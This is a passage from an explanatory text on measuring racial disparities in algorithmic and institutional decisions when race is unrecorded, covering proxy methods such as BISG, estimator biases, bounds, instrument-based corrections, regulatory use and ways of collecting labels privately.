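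In the top row, the threshold estimator labels everyone in the north A and everyone in the south B, so its estimate is the difference between the neighbourhoods' error rates, 10 minus 5. The weighted estimator assigns group A 80 percent of the north's 50 errors and 20 percent of the south's 100, or 60 errors among 1,000 people, which is A's true error rate.

In the middle row, both estimators understate the disparity. The true disparity is 5 points, but an auditor with a tolerance of ±4 points would pass the model on either estimate. In the bottom row, both estimates have the wrong sign.

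### Why a calibrated proxy can understate a disparity

Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, worked out the bias of the weighted estimator. Let M be 1 if a person belongs to group B and 0 if not, let W be 1 if the model was wrong and 0 if it was right, and let p be the person's probability of belonging to B. If the proxy is calibrated, the average of p equals the average of M, which is the group's share of the population. So

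weighted error rate = average(p × W) ÷ share

true error rate = average(M × W) ÷ share

bias = −average[(M − p) × W] ÷ share

Now take people with the same proxy information, for instance everyone on the north side. Their p is the average of M among them, so the average of (M − p) × W is the covariance between M and W within that set. Averaging over all such sets gives

bias = −(average covariance between membership and error, given the proxy) ÷ (group's share of the population)

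The formula can be checked on the middle row. On each side of town, the covariance is 0.2 × 0.8 × 5 points, or 0.8 points. Group B makes up half the population, so the bias is −0.8 ÷ 0.5, or −1.6 points. This lowers the estimate for B from 10 to 8.4 percent. The estimate for A rises by the same amount, from 5 to 6.6 percent, so the disparity shrinks from 5 points to 1.8.

Even calibrated probabilities can bias estimates of each group's error rate. A calibrated probability gives the share of a neighbourhood's residents who belong to group B, but not whether the model's errors affected those residents or their neighbours. The weighted estimator divides the errors in proportion to the probabilities, so if group B has more than its share of the errors, the estimator wrongly attributes some of them to group A.

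The bias disappears if, among people with the same name and address, the model's errors are unrelated to race. Chen and colleagues note that this condition always holds for a decision that depends only on information in the proxy. The condition is less plausible for most audited models, which use medical notes or credit histories that can differ by race even between neighbours. McCartan and colleagues consider it more plausible for a manager who reviews job applications only on paper.

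The estimate for a small group is especially weak if the proxy barely identifies its members. In the extreme case, where the proxy gives everyone a 1 percent probability of belonging to the group, the weighted estimate for the group equals the average error rate of the whole population, whatever the group's true rate.

### When the threshold estimator overstates a disparity

The threshold estimator has two sources of bias, which can act in opposite directions. One arises when members of a group live in areas where few others from that group do. The estimator labels them as the other group or drops them, so the group's estimate is based on people in areas where the group is concentrated. If outcomes are worse in those areas, the estimate makes the group's outcomes look worse than they are. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a lender approves everyone in a rich neighbourhood and nobody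 in a poor one. One racial group makes up 70 percent of the rich neighbourhood and 30 percent of the poor one, and the other group makes up the rest. The true gap in approval rates is 40 points, but the threshold estimator gives 100.

The other source of error is people from the advantaged group who live in the same areas as the disadvantaged group and are mislabelled as members of it. If they do better than their disadvantaged neighbours, the disadvantaged group's estimate is too good and the gap looks too small. If they do worse, the gap looks too large. The threshold estimator therefore always overstates a disparity when the disadvantaged group does worse where it is concentrated, the advantaged group does better where it is concentrated, and members of the disadvantaged group do at least as well as their neighbours.

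Chen and colleagues tested both estimators on about 17 million American mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 that recorded the applicants' race. The public data has no names, so they used the racial mix of each applicant's census tract as a proxy. The threshold estimator underestimated the approval rates of Black and Hispanic applicants and overstated their gaps with White applicants. The weighted estimator understated the gaps.

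The overstatement grew as the researchers raised the cut-off from 50 to 90 percent, and the share of applicants without a label rose from 6.5 to 63 percent. Lower cut-offs gave more accurate estimates here, but Chen and colleagues warn against relying on this, because the two biases happened to offset each other more closely. An auditor who sets the cut-off after seeing the results can influence the size of the reported disparity.

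### What happens with real names

McCartan and colleagues tested BISG on North Carolina voters, whose race and party are both on record, to see how it performs when the outcome is strongly related to race even among neighbours. Black voters registered as Democrats at a rate 54.6 percentage points higher than White voters, but the most popular estimator based on BISG put the gap at 24.1 points. The paper's own correction came much closer. An audited model's errors probably depend less on race than party registration does, so the bias in most audits should be smaller.

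Xin and colleagues studied regressions that use a proxy label in place of true race, which is closer to what regulators do. They matched each of the North Carolina voters to the average monthly car-insurance premium for people of the same age group and sex in the voter's ZIP code. The premiums were for a driver with a clean record, good credit and a 2017 Honda Accord.

To isolate the effect of mislabelling, the researchers replaced each voter's premium with the average for their true race, then compared the proxy groups. Every gap shrank because each proxy group included people of other races. The researchers then repeated the comparison with the matched premiums. The table shows how many more dollars a month each group paid than White voters.

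| Group | Self-reported race | Proxy race, effect of mislabelling alone | Proxy race, matched premiums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 2.66 | 1.71 | 3.42 |
| Hispanic | 3.55 | 2.52 | 3.32 |
| Asian | 2.04 | 1.68 | 1.77 |
| All others | 2.53 | 1.33 | 2.93 |

With the matched premiums, the proxy overstated the gap for Black voters by 29 percent and understated it for Hispanic and Asian voters. Adjusting for age, sex and neighbourhood income, poverty and unemployment brought the Hispanic and Asian estimates close to the results using true race, but the gap for Black voters was still 31 percent too large ($2.27 instead of $1.74).

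BIFSG erred systematically, tending to assign people to the group that predominates where they live. For every 100 Black voters in a ZIP code above the number that the statewide mix would predict, the proxy's overcount of Black voters grew by about 22. It therefore misses many Black voters in mostly White areas and mislabels White voters as Black in mostly Black areas. Its "Black" group over-represents people in mostly Black areas, which widens the measured gap if premiums are higher there. This data is unusually prone to such overstatement because everyone of the same age group and sex in a ZIP code has the same premium. Actual prices also depend on driving records and credit, so an insurer's own audit might overstate the gap less, or even understate it.

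Gosciak and colleagues used BIFSG with the weighted estimator to fill in race labels that had not yet arrived. Estimates of the groups' rates became significantly more accurate for all six diagnoses and procedures, but estimates of the gaps between groups did for only three: diabetes, electrocardiograms and HbA1c tests. BIFSG often overestimated rates for minority groups but never for White patients, so the errors did not cancel out in the gaps.

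### Replacing probabilities with labels

As with imputed labels, assigning each person to a single group makes an audit look more precise than it is. Kurbucz (2026), in *Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities*, simulated 8,000 people in four groups and estimated the differences between the groups by regression. For the difference that the data determined least well, the 95 percent intervals contained the true value 95 percent of the time when the regression used each person's probabilities for all four groups. When it used only each person's most likely group, the intervals were 39 percent narrower and contained the true value 1 percent of the time.

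Kurbucz then measured how often 464,700 registered voters in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, voted in the November general elections from 2016 to 2024. The proxy was surname alone, and the regression adjusted for voting precinct. The table shows each group's gap from White voters in standard deviations.

| Group | Self-reported race | Probabilities | Most likely label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | −0.076 | −0.011 | −0.040 |
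| Hispanic | −0.551 | −0.520 | −0.454 |
| Asian | −0.525 | −0.524 | −0.428 |

The labels understated the Hispanic and Asian gaps by about a fifth, while the probabilities came close to the true values. But the probabilities missed most of the small gap for Black voters, so an auditor using them might have concluded there was none.

Unlike the weighted estimator, this regression measures how turnout changes as the probability of belonging to a group rises. It assumes that a surname has no connection with turnout beyond what race and precinct explain, which is plausible for surnames but less so for other proxies. To study income differences, Kurbucz also tried a proxy built partly from occupation and family relationships, which predict income directly. With that proxy, the regression estimated one combination of racial gaps at −0.58, when the true value was −0.08.

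Advertising audits raise a further difficulty because platforms give outside auditors only totals. To test whether a platform's algorithm favours one group, an auditor runs two ads at the same time for the same audience and compares who sees them. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2025), in *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, studied the effects of inferring the audience's race.

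Suppose the audience is half Black and half White, and the platform shows one ad to 20 percent of the Black members and 10 percent of the White ones, and a second ad to 10 percent of the Black members and 20 percent of the White ones. The first ad's viewers are then 67 percent Black and the second's 33 percent, a difference of 33 points. If 26 percent of the people labelled Black are White and 11 percent of those labelled White are Black, roughly as in North Carolina, the auditor will measure about 61 and 40 percent, a difference of 21 points.

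Imana and colleagues simulated ads using error rates estimated from a real population and found that an uncorrected audit can miss real bias, particularly when the sample or the bias is small. They propose a correction for the expected labelling errors. Under a 2022 settlement with the Justice Department, Meta, which owns Facebook, also uses BISG to estimate the racial mix of the people who see housing, job and credit ads, and its system then adjusts who sees them. Imana and colleagues say it is unclear whether the system accounts for BISG's errors.

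### The case for proxies and the objections

Users of proxies argue that they have no other way to check for discrimination. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US consumer lending regulator, explains its method in *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014). Because lenders generally may not ask about race outside mortgages, the CFPB estimates it with BISG, which combines surname and address, and cites research showing that BISG is more accurate than either alone. Chen and colleagues report a similar problem for health plans, which can ask new members about race but not existing ones.

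This is a strong reason to do some kind of check, but it does not make the result reliable. Imana and colleagues cite a study of Uber users in which inferred race gave the wrong size for disparities but could still help show their direction. The bottom row of the invented table shows that even the direction can be wrong, though only with a particular pattern of errors. A proxy is most useful for deciding where to look. A large estimated gap justifies collecting labels from a random sample, but a small one is weak evidence of fairness.

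Proxies also raise a problem of consent. BISG can still assign race probabilities to a patient who declines to state their race, because it needs only a name and address, which the hospital already has. An organisation can reduce the harm by calculating the probabilities only for the audit, keeping them from the staff who make decisions, and reporting only totals. Even so, it is guessing something the patient chose not to disclose, and it could later use the guesses for marketing or pricing.

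Another objection is that proxies can assign people only to official racial categories. BISG uses the groups in the census tables, so it can't find a gap between Brazilian and other White patients like the one in the Boston hospital data. Gosciak and colleagues warn that treating socially constructed categories as fixed, including through methods such as BIFSG, could entrench the disparities that an audit is meant to find. They also stress that using race to look for disparities does not justify using it in decisions about individual patients.

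### How regulators have used proxies

The best-known use of BISG was in American car lending. Dealers who arrange loans can add a markup to the interest rate. In December 2013 the CFPB and the Justice Department reached a $98 million settlement with the lender Ally over racial differences in markups, based partly on BISG. They reached similar settlements with the lending businesses of Honda in 2015 and Toyota in 2016, and the CFPB also acted against Fifth Third Bank. Because Ally settled, no court ruled on whether BISG was good enough.

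Republican staff on the House Financial Services Committee called BISG "junk science" in a 2015 report. They relied partly on a study, prepared for a lenders' trade association, which found that the method overstated disparities in mortgage data. Later research found that it can understate disparities as well as overstate them.

Political support for these cases has since weakened. Congress repealed the CFPB's guidance on car-loan markups in 2018. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact, meaning practices that disadvantage a group without intent to discriminate. In November 2025 the CFPB proposed removing disparate impact from its rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Most audits that use proxies look for disparate impact, so federal regulators now have much less reason to use proxies, although lenders and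 states still can.

Insurance regulators have moved the other way and want companies to test themselves. A Colorado law of 2021 bars insurers from using outside consumer data, or algorithms that rely on it, in ways that unfairly discriminate. In September 2023 the state's insurance division published a draft rule on how life insurers should test for this every year:

- The insurer infers each applicant's race or ethnicity with BIFSG.
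- It runs regressions to see whether approvals and premiums differ by inferred race, adjusting for policy type, amount of cover, age, sex and tobacco use.
- If a difference is statistically significant and larger than a set limit, it tests the individual variables to find the cause.

The life insurers' trade association proposed a looser version in June 2024, with more choice of variables and methods. Xin and colleagues still described the testing rule as a draft in March 2026. Because the draft counts only statistically significant gaps, a small insurer could pass just by having few applicants. If mislabelling applicants' race shrank the measured gaps, the test would also be easier to pass, and an insurer that passed would never reach the step that looks for a cause.

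New York's Insurance Circular Letter No. 7, issued in July 2024, is guidance and leaves more to the insurer. It encourages insurers to measure whether their underwriting and pricing disproportionately affect protected groups, but they are not expected to collect more data on race. They may use data they already have or infer race with "accepted statistical methodologies", and the letter does not prescribe one. An insurer could therefore choose between the threshold and weighted estimators, which gave errors in opposite directions on the same mortgage data.

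## Bounding or correcting a disparity when race is unobserved

The threshold and weighted estimators each produce a single figure, but several different disparities can fit the same names, addresses and errors equally well. Statisticians call a quantity identified if unlimited data of the same kind would determine its value, and partially identified if such data would only narrow it to a range. A model's overall error rate is identified even if nobody's race is on file, but the disparity between two groups usually isn't.

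An auditor can report the whole range, known as bounds, or add an assumption that narrows it, sometimes to a single figure.

### Filling the gaps in the best and worst way

The simplest bounds require no proxy and no assumption about why labels are missing. To find the largest disparity against group B that is consistent with the records, the auditor assigns every unlabelled error to group B and every unlabelled correct decision to group A. The reverse assignment gives the other end of the range.

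Suppose an insurer has 80,000 requests from group A, with an error rate of 6 percent, and 20,000 from group B, with an error rate of 9 percent, so the true disparity is 3 percentage points. Labels are missing completely at random, but the auditor doesn't know that. The last column shows the ordinary 95 percent margin of error from a complete-case analysis.

| Recorded rate | Lowest possible disparity (points) | Highest possible disparity (points) | Complete-case margin (points) |
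|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.0 | 3.0 | ±0.4 |
| 95% | 0.8 | 4.9 | ±0.4 |
| 90% | −0.9 | 6.9 | ±0.5 |
| 80% | −3.7 | 11.3 | ±0.5 |
| 50% | −11.6 | 28.8 | ±0.6 |
| 13% | −39.2 | 71.0 | ±1.2 |

Even with labels for 90 percent of requests, the auditor can't tell which group has the higher error rate. The range of possible disparities widens quickly as labels go missing because errors are rare, and a few hundred unlabelled errors can greatly change a small group's error rate.

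The last column shows sampling error, which would shrink tenfold with a hundred times as many requests, but the range in the middle columns would not shrink, because it comes from not knowing which group the unlabelled people belong to. When race is recorded for 13 percent of people, roughly the rate in Anterior's audit, the range is 110 points wide and the margin of error is barely 2.

Some of these extremes are implausible. The highest disparity in the bottom row requires group B to make only 8 percent of requests and have errors on 72 percent of them. If the auditor knows from enrolment figures that group B makes 20 percent of requests, the range for that row shrinks to between −6.8 and +29.1 points, a third of its original width, but still includes zero. Proxies supply the same kind of information in much finer detail, since census tables give the racial mix of each neighbourhood and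 surname.

### Combining two data sets

Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, derive the narrowest possible range for a disparity when the auditor has two data sets whose individuals cannot be linked. One holds proxies and outcomes, such as an insurer's file of names, addresses and model errors, and the other holds proxies and race, such as census tables. They prove that these data cannot determine the exact disparity unless the proxy perfectly predicts either race or the outcome.

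Consider one proxy cell, meaning all the people with the same proxy information, such as everyone called Garcia in one ZIP code. Let a be the share of them who belong to the group and e the share on whom the model was wrong. The auditor knows both but not how far they overlap. The share who belong to the group and also suffered an error must satisfy

max(0, a + e − 1) ≤ overlap ≤ min(a, e)

The overlap can't be larger than the group or the number of errors, which gives the upper limit. If the group's share and the error share add up to more than 1, the overlap must be at least the excess over 1, which gives the lower limit. Dividing the overlap by a, the group's share, gives the group's error rate.

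A cell of 100 people with an error rate of e = 0.1 contains 10 errors. If the group's share of the cell is a = 0.6, the group has 60 members. Anywhere from none to all of the 10 errors could have fallen on them, so their error rate is between 0 and 16.7 percent. If a = 0.95, only 5 people are outside the group, and they can account for at most 5 errors. At least 5 must have fallen on members, so the group's error rate is between 5.3 and 10.5 percent.

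The purer cell gives a much narrower range for its dominant group, but the error rate of the other 5 people could be anything from 0 to 100 percent. A useful comparison therefore needs nearly pure cells for each group. The formula shows that when the model errs on 10 percent of a cell, the cell is informative only if one group makes up more than 90 percent of it. The threshold is higher for rarer errors.

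To get bounds for the whole population, the auditor adds up the smallest overlaps across all cells for the lower bound and the largest for the upper bound. Suppose 1,000 people live in each half of a city, with group A concentrated in the north and group B in the south. The model errs on 50 people in the north and 100 in the south.

| Share of each side in its main group | Errors that could belong to group B | Disparity, B minus A (points) |
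|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 to 150 | −15 to +15 |
| 90% | 0 to 150 | −15 to +15 |
| 95% | 50 to 150 | −5 to +15 |
| 99% | 90 to 110 | +3 to +7 |

Knowing where people live is no help here until segregation passes 90 percent. At 99 percent it settles which group does worse.

Kallus and colleagues tested the method on 14,903 applications from the public mortgage data that Chen and colleagues used, hiding the applicants' race from it. Their proxy was county, income or both. Every range contained the true gap in approval rates, but all were wide and included zero. Sampling error widened them very little. For income alone, the researchers also assumed that the racial mix of approved applicants, and of rejected ones, changes only gradually with income. Lenders then appeared to approve White applicants at least about as often as Black ones, but the size of the gap remained unclear.

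Their other example used a much better proxy, and few auditors have one as good. The researchers tested an algorithm that recommends a high or low dose of warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose varies widely, using data on 4,891 White, Black and Asian patients. The proxy was genetic variants, which predict both a patient's race and the right dose. Across the whole range of possible disparities, the algorithm was less likely to recommend a high dose correctly for Asian patients than for the others. Adding patients' current medications to the proxy showed that the algorithm did better for Black patients than for the rest, though a direct comparison of White and Black patients stayed inconclusive.

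To allow for sampling error as well, Kallus and colleagues extend each end of the range by 1.96 times that end's standard error. In large samples, the resulting interval covers the entire range at least 95 percent of the time. Collecting more cases shrinks the extensions, but only a better proxy or an added assumption narrows the range itself.

### Two estimators that bracket the truth

These bounds are especially weak for rare outcomes. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) studied whether the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits Black taxpayers more often than others. The IRS does not record race and audits about 0.5 percent of returns. Kallus and colleagues' bounds could not rule out a disparity in either direction, so Elzayn and colleagues added an assumption.

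They compare two estimators that both start from each person's probability of belonging to the group. One is the weighted estimator. The other, the linear estimator, fits a straight line to the outcome against the probability and takes the difference between the line's values at probabilities of 0 and 1. If the probabilities are calibrated, then with enough data

weighted estimate = true disparity − (average covariance of group membership and outcome among people with the same probability) ÷ (variance of group membership)

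linear estimate = true disparity + (average covariance of probability and outcome among people of the same group) ÷ (variance of the probability)

If both covariances have the same sign, the true disparity lies between the weighted and linear estimates. The weighted estimate is the lower bound when the covariances are positive and the upper bound when they are negative.

The table returns to the city where each side is 80 percent one group.

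| Error rates in the north (A, B) | Error rates in the south (A, B) | True disparity | Weighted | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, 8% | 8%, 11% | 4.8 points | 2.9 points | 8.0 points |
| 6%, 2% | 10%, 6% | −1.6 points | 1.0 points | 2.7 points |

In the top row, group B does worse than its neighbours, and people in the mostly-B area do worse whichever group they belong to. Both covariances are positive, and the true disparity lies inside the bracket. In the bottom row, group B does better than its neighbours, the covariances have opposite signs, and the true disparity lies outside the bracket.

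The weighted estimate equals the linear one multiplied by a positive fraction, so the two always have the same sign and the bracket between them never includes zero. An auditor who uses the bracket to show which group does worse is relying entirely on the assumption about the covariances, so that assumption needs evidence.

### Tax audits in the United States

Elzayn and colleagues used about 148 million returns for tax year 2014, of which the IRS audited 780,627. They estimated each taxpayer's probability of being Black from first name, surname and neighbourhood. To check the signs of the covariances, Treasury staff matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina's voter register, which records race.

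In the matched data, the IRS audited Black taxpayers more often than non-Black taxpayers with the same estimated probability of being Black. Within each racial group, it also audited people with higher probabilities more often. Both covariances were positive and statistically significant. One reason the researchers suggest is that Black taxpayers are less often married, and unmarried taxpayers may face more audits of the tax credits they claim for children.

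The weighted estimate was that the IRS audited 1.24 percent of Black taxpayers and 0.43 percent of others, a gap of 0.81 percentage points. The linear estimate of the gap was 1.34 points. The IRS therefore audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else.

The 95 percent confidence interval for the weighted estimate ran from 0.81 to 0.82 points, so sampling error was negligible. The bracket is 0.53 points wide, about fifty times as wide as the confidence interval, and more returns would not narrow it.

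The gap was 1.95 to 2.89 points among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment for low- and middle-income workers, and 0.10 to 0.18 points among everyone else. Computers select most EITC audits without using race. In simulations, selecting returns for wrongly claimed credits led to more audits of Black claimants than of others, while selecting them for total underreported tax led to fewer. The researchers attribute much of the disparity to the IRS's decision to prioritise wrongly claimed credits.

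The evidence for the bracket is weaker in some subgroups. Among people who did not claim the EITC, the researchers could not establish the sign of one covariance. In the North Carolina data, that group's true disparity was slightly larger than the linear estimate, so it fell just outside the bracket. The linear estimate also may not be an upper limit for some high-income taxpayers or for married couples who claim the EITC together.

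North Carolina voters may also differ from taxpayers elsewhere. Reweighting them to resemble the country gave the same signs, and so did voter records from six other states, although fewer taxpayers could be matched to those records. The method takes only two signs from the matched data, so it still works if the size of the disparity is different elsewhere. It therefore assumes less than applying North Carolina's disparity to everyone would.

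Checking signs can still take many labels. In the top row of the city table, group B's error rate is three points higher than its neighbours'. By the earlier power formula, detecting a gap that size takes roughly a thousand labelled people from each group, and more if the groups are unevenly mixed.

### Using surnames as an instrument

McCartan and colleagues estimate a single figure for the disparity instead of a range. Their method, Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation (BIRDiE), assumes that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race who live in the same place and share any other recorded characteristics. Surname can then serve as an instrument, a variable connected to the outcome only through the factor under study, here race.

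Suppose a neighbourhood has 1,000 people called Washington, 90 percent of them Black, and 1,000 called Miller, 20 percent of them Black. Everyone else is White. The model errs on 9.5 percent of the Washingtons and 6 percent of the Millers. If surname matters only through race, then

9.5 = 0.9 × Black error rate + 0.1 × White error rate

6 = 0.2 × Black error rate + 0.8 × White error rate

The only solution is an error rate of 10 percent for Black residents and 5 percent for White residents, a disparity of 5 percentage points. The weighted estimator gives 2.5 points on the same data because it assumes that Black and White residents named Washington have the same error rate.

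Real data contain thousands of surnames and only a few racial groups, so there are far more equations than unknowns. When the data are noisy, solving them directly can produce impossible answers, such as a negative error rate. BIRDiE instead fits a model that keeps every rate between 0 and 100 percent and can pool information across neighbourhoods. It starts from the BISG probabilities, estimates the rates, uses each person's outcome to update their probabilities, and repeats until the estimates stop changing. Because the model can estimate separate rates for each place, an address can affect the outcome directly without violating the assumption. The linear estimator does not allow this because it combines name and address in one probability.

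In the test on North Carolina voters described earlier, the best version of BIRDiE estimated the gap in Democratic registration at 48.5 points, against a true gap of 54.6. The weighted estimator gave 24.1 and the threshold estimator 32.5. BIRDiE removed about 80 percent of the weighted estimator's error, but the remaining 6 points would be more than many audits could tolerate.

The assumption fails when names affect outcomes directly, as when a recruiter rejects applicants with foreign-sounding surnames or a political campaign uses surnames to decide whom to contact. It also fails if, for example, Indian and Korean applicants fare differently, since their surnames also differ.

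Suppose that in the same neighbourhood the model uses surnames and errs on 9.5 percent of Washingtons and 6 percent of Millers, whatever their race. The error rate is then 8.9 percent for Black residents and 6.4 percent for White residents, a true disparity of 2.5 points. The weighted estimator would be exactly right, while BIRDiE's assumption would give an estimate twice as large. The auditor would see the same records in both cases.

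To test how sensitive their result was, McCartan and colleagues sorted most surnames into nine groups based mainly on family origin, using historical census records and lists of Asian surnames. They then repeated the analysis, assuming only that surnames were unrelated to party within each group. The estimated registration rates moved by 1 point on average and by 3.6 points at most. This suggests that differences in family origin did not greatly distort the result, but the test can't detect discrimination against particular names within a group.

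### A simpler regression for credit approval

*Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer, 2025) proposes a similar method for lenders, based on ordinary regression. The analyst regresses each decision, coded 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, on the applicant's probabilities of belonging to each racial group. Each group's coefficient is its estimated approval rate. A maximum likelihood version, which chooses the rates that make the observed decisions most probable, gives nearly identical results in large samples.

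The method needs three conditions:

- The probabilities are calibrated for the lender's own applicants.
- Among people of the same race, the information used to predict race is unrelated to approval.
- The probabilities vary enough between applicants to tell the groups apart.

When the proxy includes an address, the condition about approval is stricter than BIRDiE's because it rules out any direct effect of neighbourhood on approval. Fisher and colleagues simulated such an effect by changing the approval rate in one of five areas. Their estimators were more sensitive to it than the threshold and weighted estimators, and a change of about 30 points made them less accurate than these simpler methods. They suggest predicting race from surname alone if neighbourhood is likely to affect approval directly.

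Predicting race from surname alone makes the estimates noisier. If the Washingtons were 55 percent Black and the Millers 45 percent, the disparity would be the difference between their error rates divided by 0.1 instead of 0.7. A one-point chance variation in that difference would then move the estimate by 10 points instead of 1.4. A higher condition number indicates more of this instability, and Fisher and colleagues recommend checking it before trusting any estimate. In their main test, it averaged about 6 with surname and address and 19 with surname alone.

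That test used 54,248 mortgage applications from the Los Angeles area in 2023, which recorded race. Lenders approved Black applicants at 86.9 percent of the rate for White applicants. Mortgage applicants differ from the general population, which undermines calibration. Hispanic people made up 45.1 percent of residents but only 17.4 percent of applicants. The researchers therefore adjusted the starting racial mix for applicants' incomes, which lowered the Hispanic share to 26.0 percent. The adjustment did not improve the estimate for Asian and Pacific Islander applicants, which was 15.9 percent when their actual share was 31.4 percent.

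The typical error in the Black-to-White approval ratio was 10.6 points with the weighted estimator and the unadjusted mix, and fell to 2.2 points with the regression and the adjusted mix. All the simpler estimators made the lenders look closer to equal treatment than they were.

This is weaker evidence than BIRDiE's voter test. The mortgage data contain no surnames, so the researchers generated them at random from census figures for each applicant's race. This guaranteed that the surnames were unrelated to approval among people of the same race. The test shows that the regression works with real addresses and an imperfect racial mix, but not that real surnames meet this condition.

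### What each assumption adds

The Washingtons and Millers give a different answer under each method.

| Method | Assumption | Disparity (Black minus White) |
|---|---|---|
| Data-combination bounds | None beyond calibrated probabilities | −17.2 to +14.1 points |
| Bracketing | The two covariances have the same sign | 2.5 to 5.0 points |
| Weighted estimator | Race is unrelated to errors among people with the same surname | 2.5 points |
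| BIRDiE or the regression | Surname is unrelated to errors among people of the same race | 5.0 points |

The bounds are the safest result but the least useful, because a company could not use them to decide whether to change its model. They are still worth calculating first. If the range excludes zero, as it does in part of the warfarin study, it shows which group does worse without relying on any theory of how the outcome arises.

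When the bounds are too wide, the choice between the other methods depends on what the model uses. The weighted estimator suits a model that uses only the information in the proxy. BIRDiE's assumption is more plausible if the model never uses names but relies on medical or financial history that differs by race. Many models fall between these cases, and the bracket suits them better than either estimate alone, provided there is some evidence about the signs.

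An audit's own records can't supply that evidence if they contain no race labels. To test the weighted estimator's assumption, the auditor would have to compare error rates for Black and White people with the same surname. If the true rates were 10 and 5 percent, a test with 80 percent power would need about 180 White people named Washington. Only one Washington in ten is White, so the auditor would have to find out the race of about 1,800 people with that surname.

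## Collecting or linking labels for an audit, and auditing without them

Bounds and corrections often leave an auditor in need of real labels, if only to test an assumption about surnames. The argument for gathering them runs like this:

1. An organisation should find out whether its model serves some groups worse than others.
2. It can't find out without knowing who belongs to which group.
3. Proxies and bounds are often too weak to replace that knowledge.
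4. So the organisation should gather the labels.

Each step is open to objection, mostly from people who also want fairer models. Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues (2020), in *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand*, interviewed 38 people who work on or near algorithmic fairness at 26 organisations, most of them technology companies. Almost all described the lack of demographic data as a serious barrier. They could usually get age and gender, but few outside hiring, health care and parts of finance had data on race. Andrus and Villeneuve (2022), in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, describe what can go wrong when an organisation collects demographic data.

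### Objections to gathering labels

Finding a disparity does not fix it. Several interviewees said their companies avoided looking for discrimination because they feared that finding it without a plan to correct it would invite lawsuits. Others tested their models on groups that company policy did not mention, and a substantial minority had to shelve that work. People who disclose their race to a company that won't act on what it finds take a risk without benefiting. Andrus and colleagues therefore advise organisations to decide on their goal, and establish who has the power to act on the results, before collecting any data.

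The remedy for a disparity may have little to do with the model. At one health-care organisation, a model predicted worse outcomes from sepsis for patients who spoke English as a second language. Staff needed a language field to find this problem, and they traced part of it to a lack of Spanish-language material about sepsis.

**The labels may record the wrong thing.** A person's own description of their race can differ from how strangers see them. If a recruiter rejects people because of the race they appear to be, an audit based on self-reported race will miss some of the discrimination. Andrus and Villeneuve also object that whoever designs the form decides which groups exist. Some Native American tribes that ran their own data collection rejected "blood quantum", an outside standard that defines membership by share of ancestry. But more detailed categories mean smaller groups, and one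 health-care interviewee worried about patients who end up alone in a category. These problems are a good reason to choose labels that match the suspected harm and to consult the groups concerned, but they don't show that an auditor can compare groups without labels.

**People may refuse to answer.** Labels from a survey that few people answer can be as misleading as a proxy. An interviewee in finance said response rates to optional surveys were so low that the company used the answers only to check its inferred labels. When a social media team asked users whether they would share more about themselves, the users wanted to know what the platform would then stop showing them. Such distrust can be justified. Users of the dating app Grindr became much less willing to state their HIV status after learning that the app had shared it with analytics firms.

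The most serious worry is misuse. In 2019 the US government used prisoners' demographic and criminal records to build PATTERN, a tool for predicting reoffending and guiding rehabilitation. In March 2020 officials told the Bureau of Prisons to use it to help decide who could move to home confinement during the pandemic, though the data had not been collected for that purpose. A company could sell its labels, lose them in a breach or hand them to a government agency. A few of the interviewees did not trust their own employers to use such data only for fairness checks.

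The risk of misuse is the strongest objection to collecting labels, because nobody can undo a disclosure and later managers can drop their predecessors' promises. But it applies mainly to a permanent race field that staff can see. An auditor who asks 400 randomly chosen people, as in the earlier example of follow-up calls, and then deletes the answers puts 400 people at risk instead of 20,000.

### Separating the labels from the decisions

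The simplest protection is to collect labels in a voluntary survey, separate from the application, and keep them from anyone who makes decisions. Some American lenders do something similar with inferred race. Their compliance teams test each finished model and send it back if it fails, while the engineers never see the labels. This makes the test harder to game, but the engineers may not learn why a model failed.

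A company can send its decisions to a trusted third party that already holds the labels, such as a national statistics office. The third party matches the decisions to the labels, counts the outcomes in each group and returns only the counts, so the company never receives the labels. Nobody has to answer a new question, so refusals are not a problem, but people missing from the third party's register are still a problem.

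If no single body is trusted to hold the answers, the survey software can split each one between two bodies. Suppose it codes membership of group B as 1 and everything else as 0. It might split a 1 into 640 and 361, which add up to 1 if the thousands are ignored, and a 0 into 275 and 725. It picks the first number at random each time, so neither body can learn anything from its number alone. Each body then adds up its numbers for the cases the model got wrong and publishes the total. The two totals, added in the same way, give the number of errors in group B, and the bodies would have to collude to learn anyone's answer. Instagram, which Meta owns, announced a scheme of this type in 2022.

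Published counts can still reveal information about a person, for example if a group has one member in a small town. Statistics offices therefore round counts and withhold small ones. Another method, differential privacy, adds random noise so that the published results would be almost equally likely whether or not any one person was in the data. At a fairly strict setting (a privacy parameter ε of 0.5), the noise on a count has a standard deviation of about 2.8. That moves the error rate by about 1.4 percentage points for a group of 200, which is less than the 2 points of ordinary sampling error in the invented audit's group B. For a group of 20 it moves the rate by 14 points, so the noise most distorts the results for small groups, which already have too little data.

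Andrus and Villeneuve point out that encryption and noise protect people's identities but give them no say over the categories or the definition of fairness. They favour data trusts, in which an independent trustee manages data people have voluntarily pooled, and data cooperatives, in which the members manage it. They admit that companies have little reason to deal with such bodies unless someone compels them to.

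### A company system

In 2020, Airbnb started using a system called Project Lighthouse to measure whether hosts turn away guests of some races more often. Hosts see a guest's name and perhaps a photo, so the relevant label is the race a stranger would perceive. An outside partner assigns this label from names and profile photos without access to booking outcomes. Airbnb coarsens its own records until every combination of values belongs to several guests, a protection called k-anonymity. It also alters some labels when all the guests in such a group have the same one, since otherwise anyone who could place a guest in the group would know that guest's label.

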